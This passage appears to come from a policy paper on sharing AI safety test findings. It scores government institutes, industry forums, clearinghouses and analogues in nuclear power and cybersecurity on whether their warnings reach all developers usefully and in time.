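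This problem is smaller when the findings come from government tests, because the institute can write a threat assessment even if no developer volunteers a report. The institute still needs access to models, and a developer could refuse testing while benefiting from what others reveal. Withholding the assessment would punish that developer, but it would also leave the company uninformed when it is about to release a model. The institute could instead send the warning to every developer and give extra help, such as detailed advice on their own safeguards, to those that allow testing.

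The table below scores each arrangement on each part of the definition of a common input. The test case is a finding like the network takeover, or its equivalent in nuclear power and cybersecurity. Proposals are scored as if they worked as described.

| Arrangement | Do all developers facing the decision receive it? | Is it usable? | Does it arrive before they decide? | Does each know that the others have it? |
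|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat assessment from an institute | Yes, if the institute includes them all | Yes, if the advice is specific | Only if there is enough evidence early on | Yes, with a list of recipients |
| Frontier Model Forum | No, only members | Probably for jailbreaks; unknown for capabilities | Unknown | Unknown |
| O'Brien and colleagues' clearinghouse | Possibly, but not guaranteed | Probably | Possibly | Not specified |
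| Kolt and colleagues' scheme | No, only contributors | Yes | Depends on deadlines not yet set | Partly |
| Croxton and colleagues' reporting hub | Partly, with less detail for outsiders | Partly | Possibly for contributors | Partly |
| Federation of American Scientists' evaluation clearinghouse | No, it deals with auditors | No | No | No |
| EO 14409 clearinghouse | No, it deals with software flaws | No | No | No |
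| Exchange among national institutes | No, only indirectly | Yes, if it leads to a better test | Sometimes | No |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Yes, for what they publish | Partly, after redaction | Rarely | Yes, once it is public |
| INPO's operating lessons | Yes, all American operators | Yes | Often, but only after a first event | Yes |
| Centres for sharing cyber threats | No, only members | Often | Sometimes | Partly |
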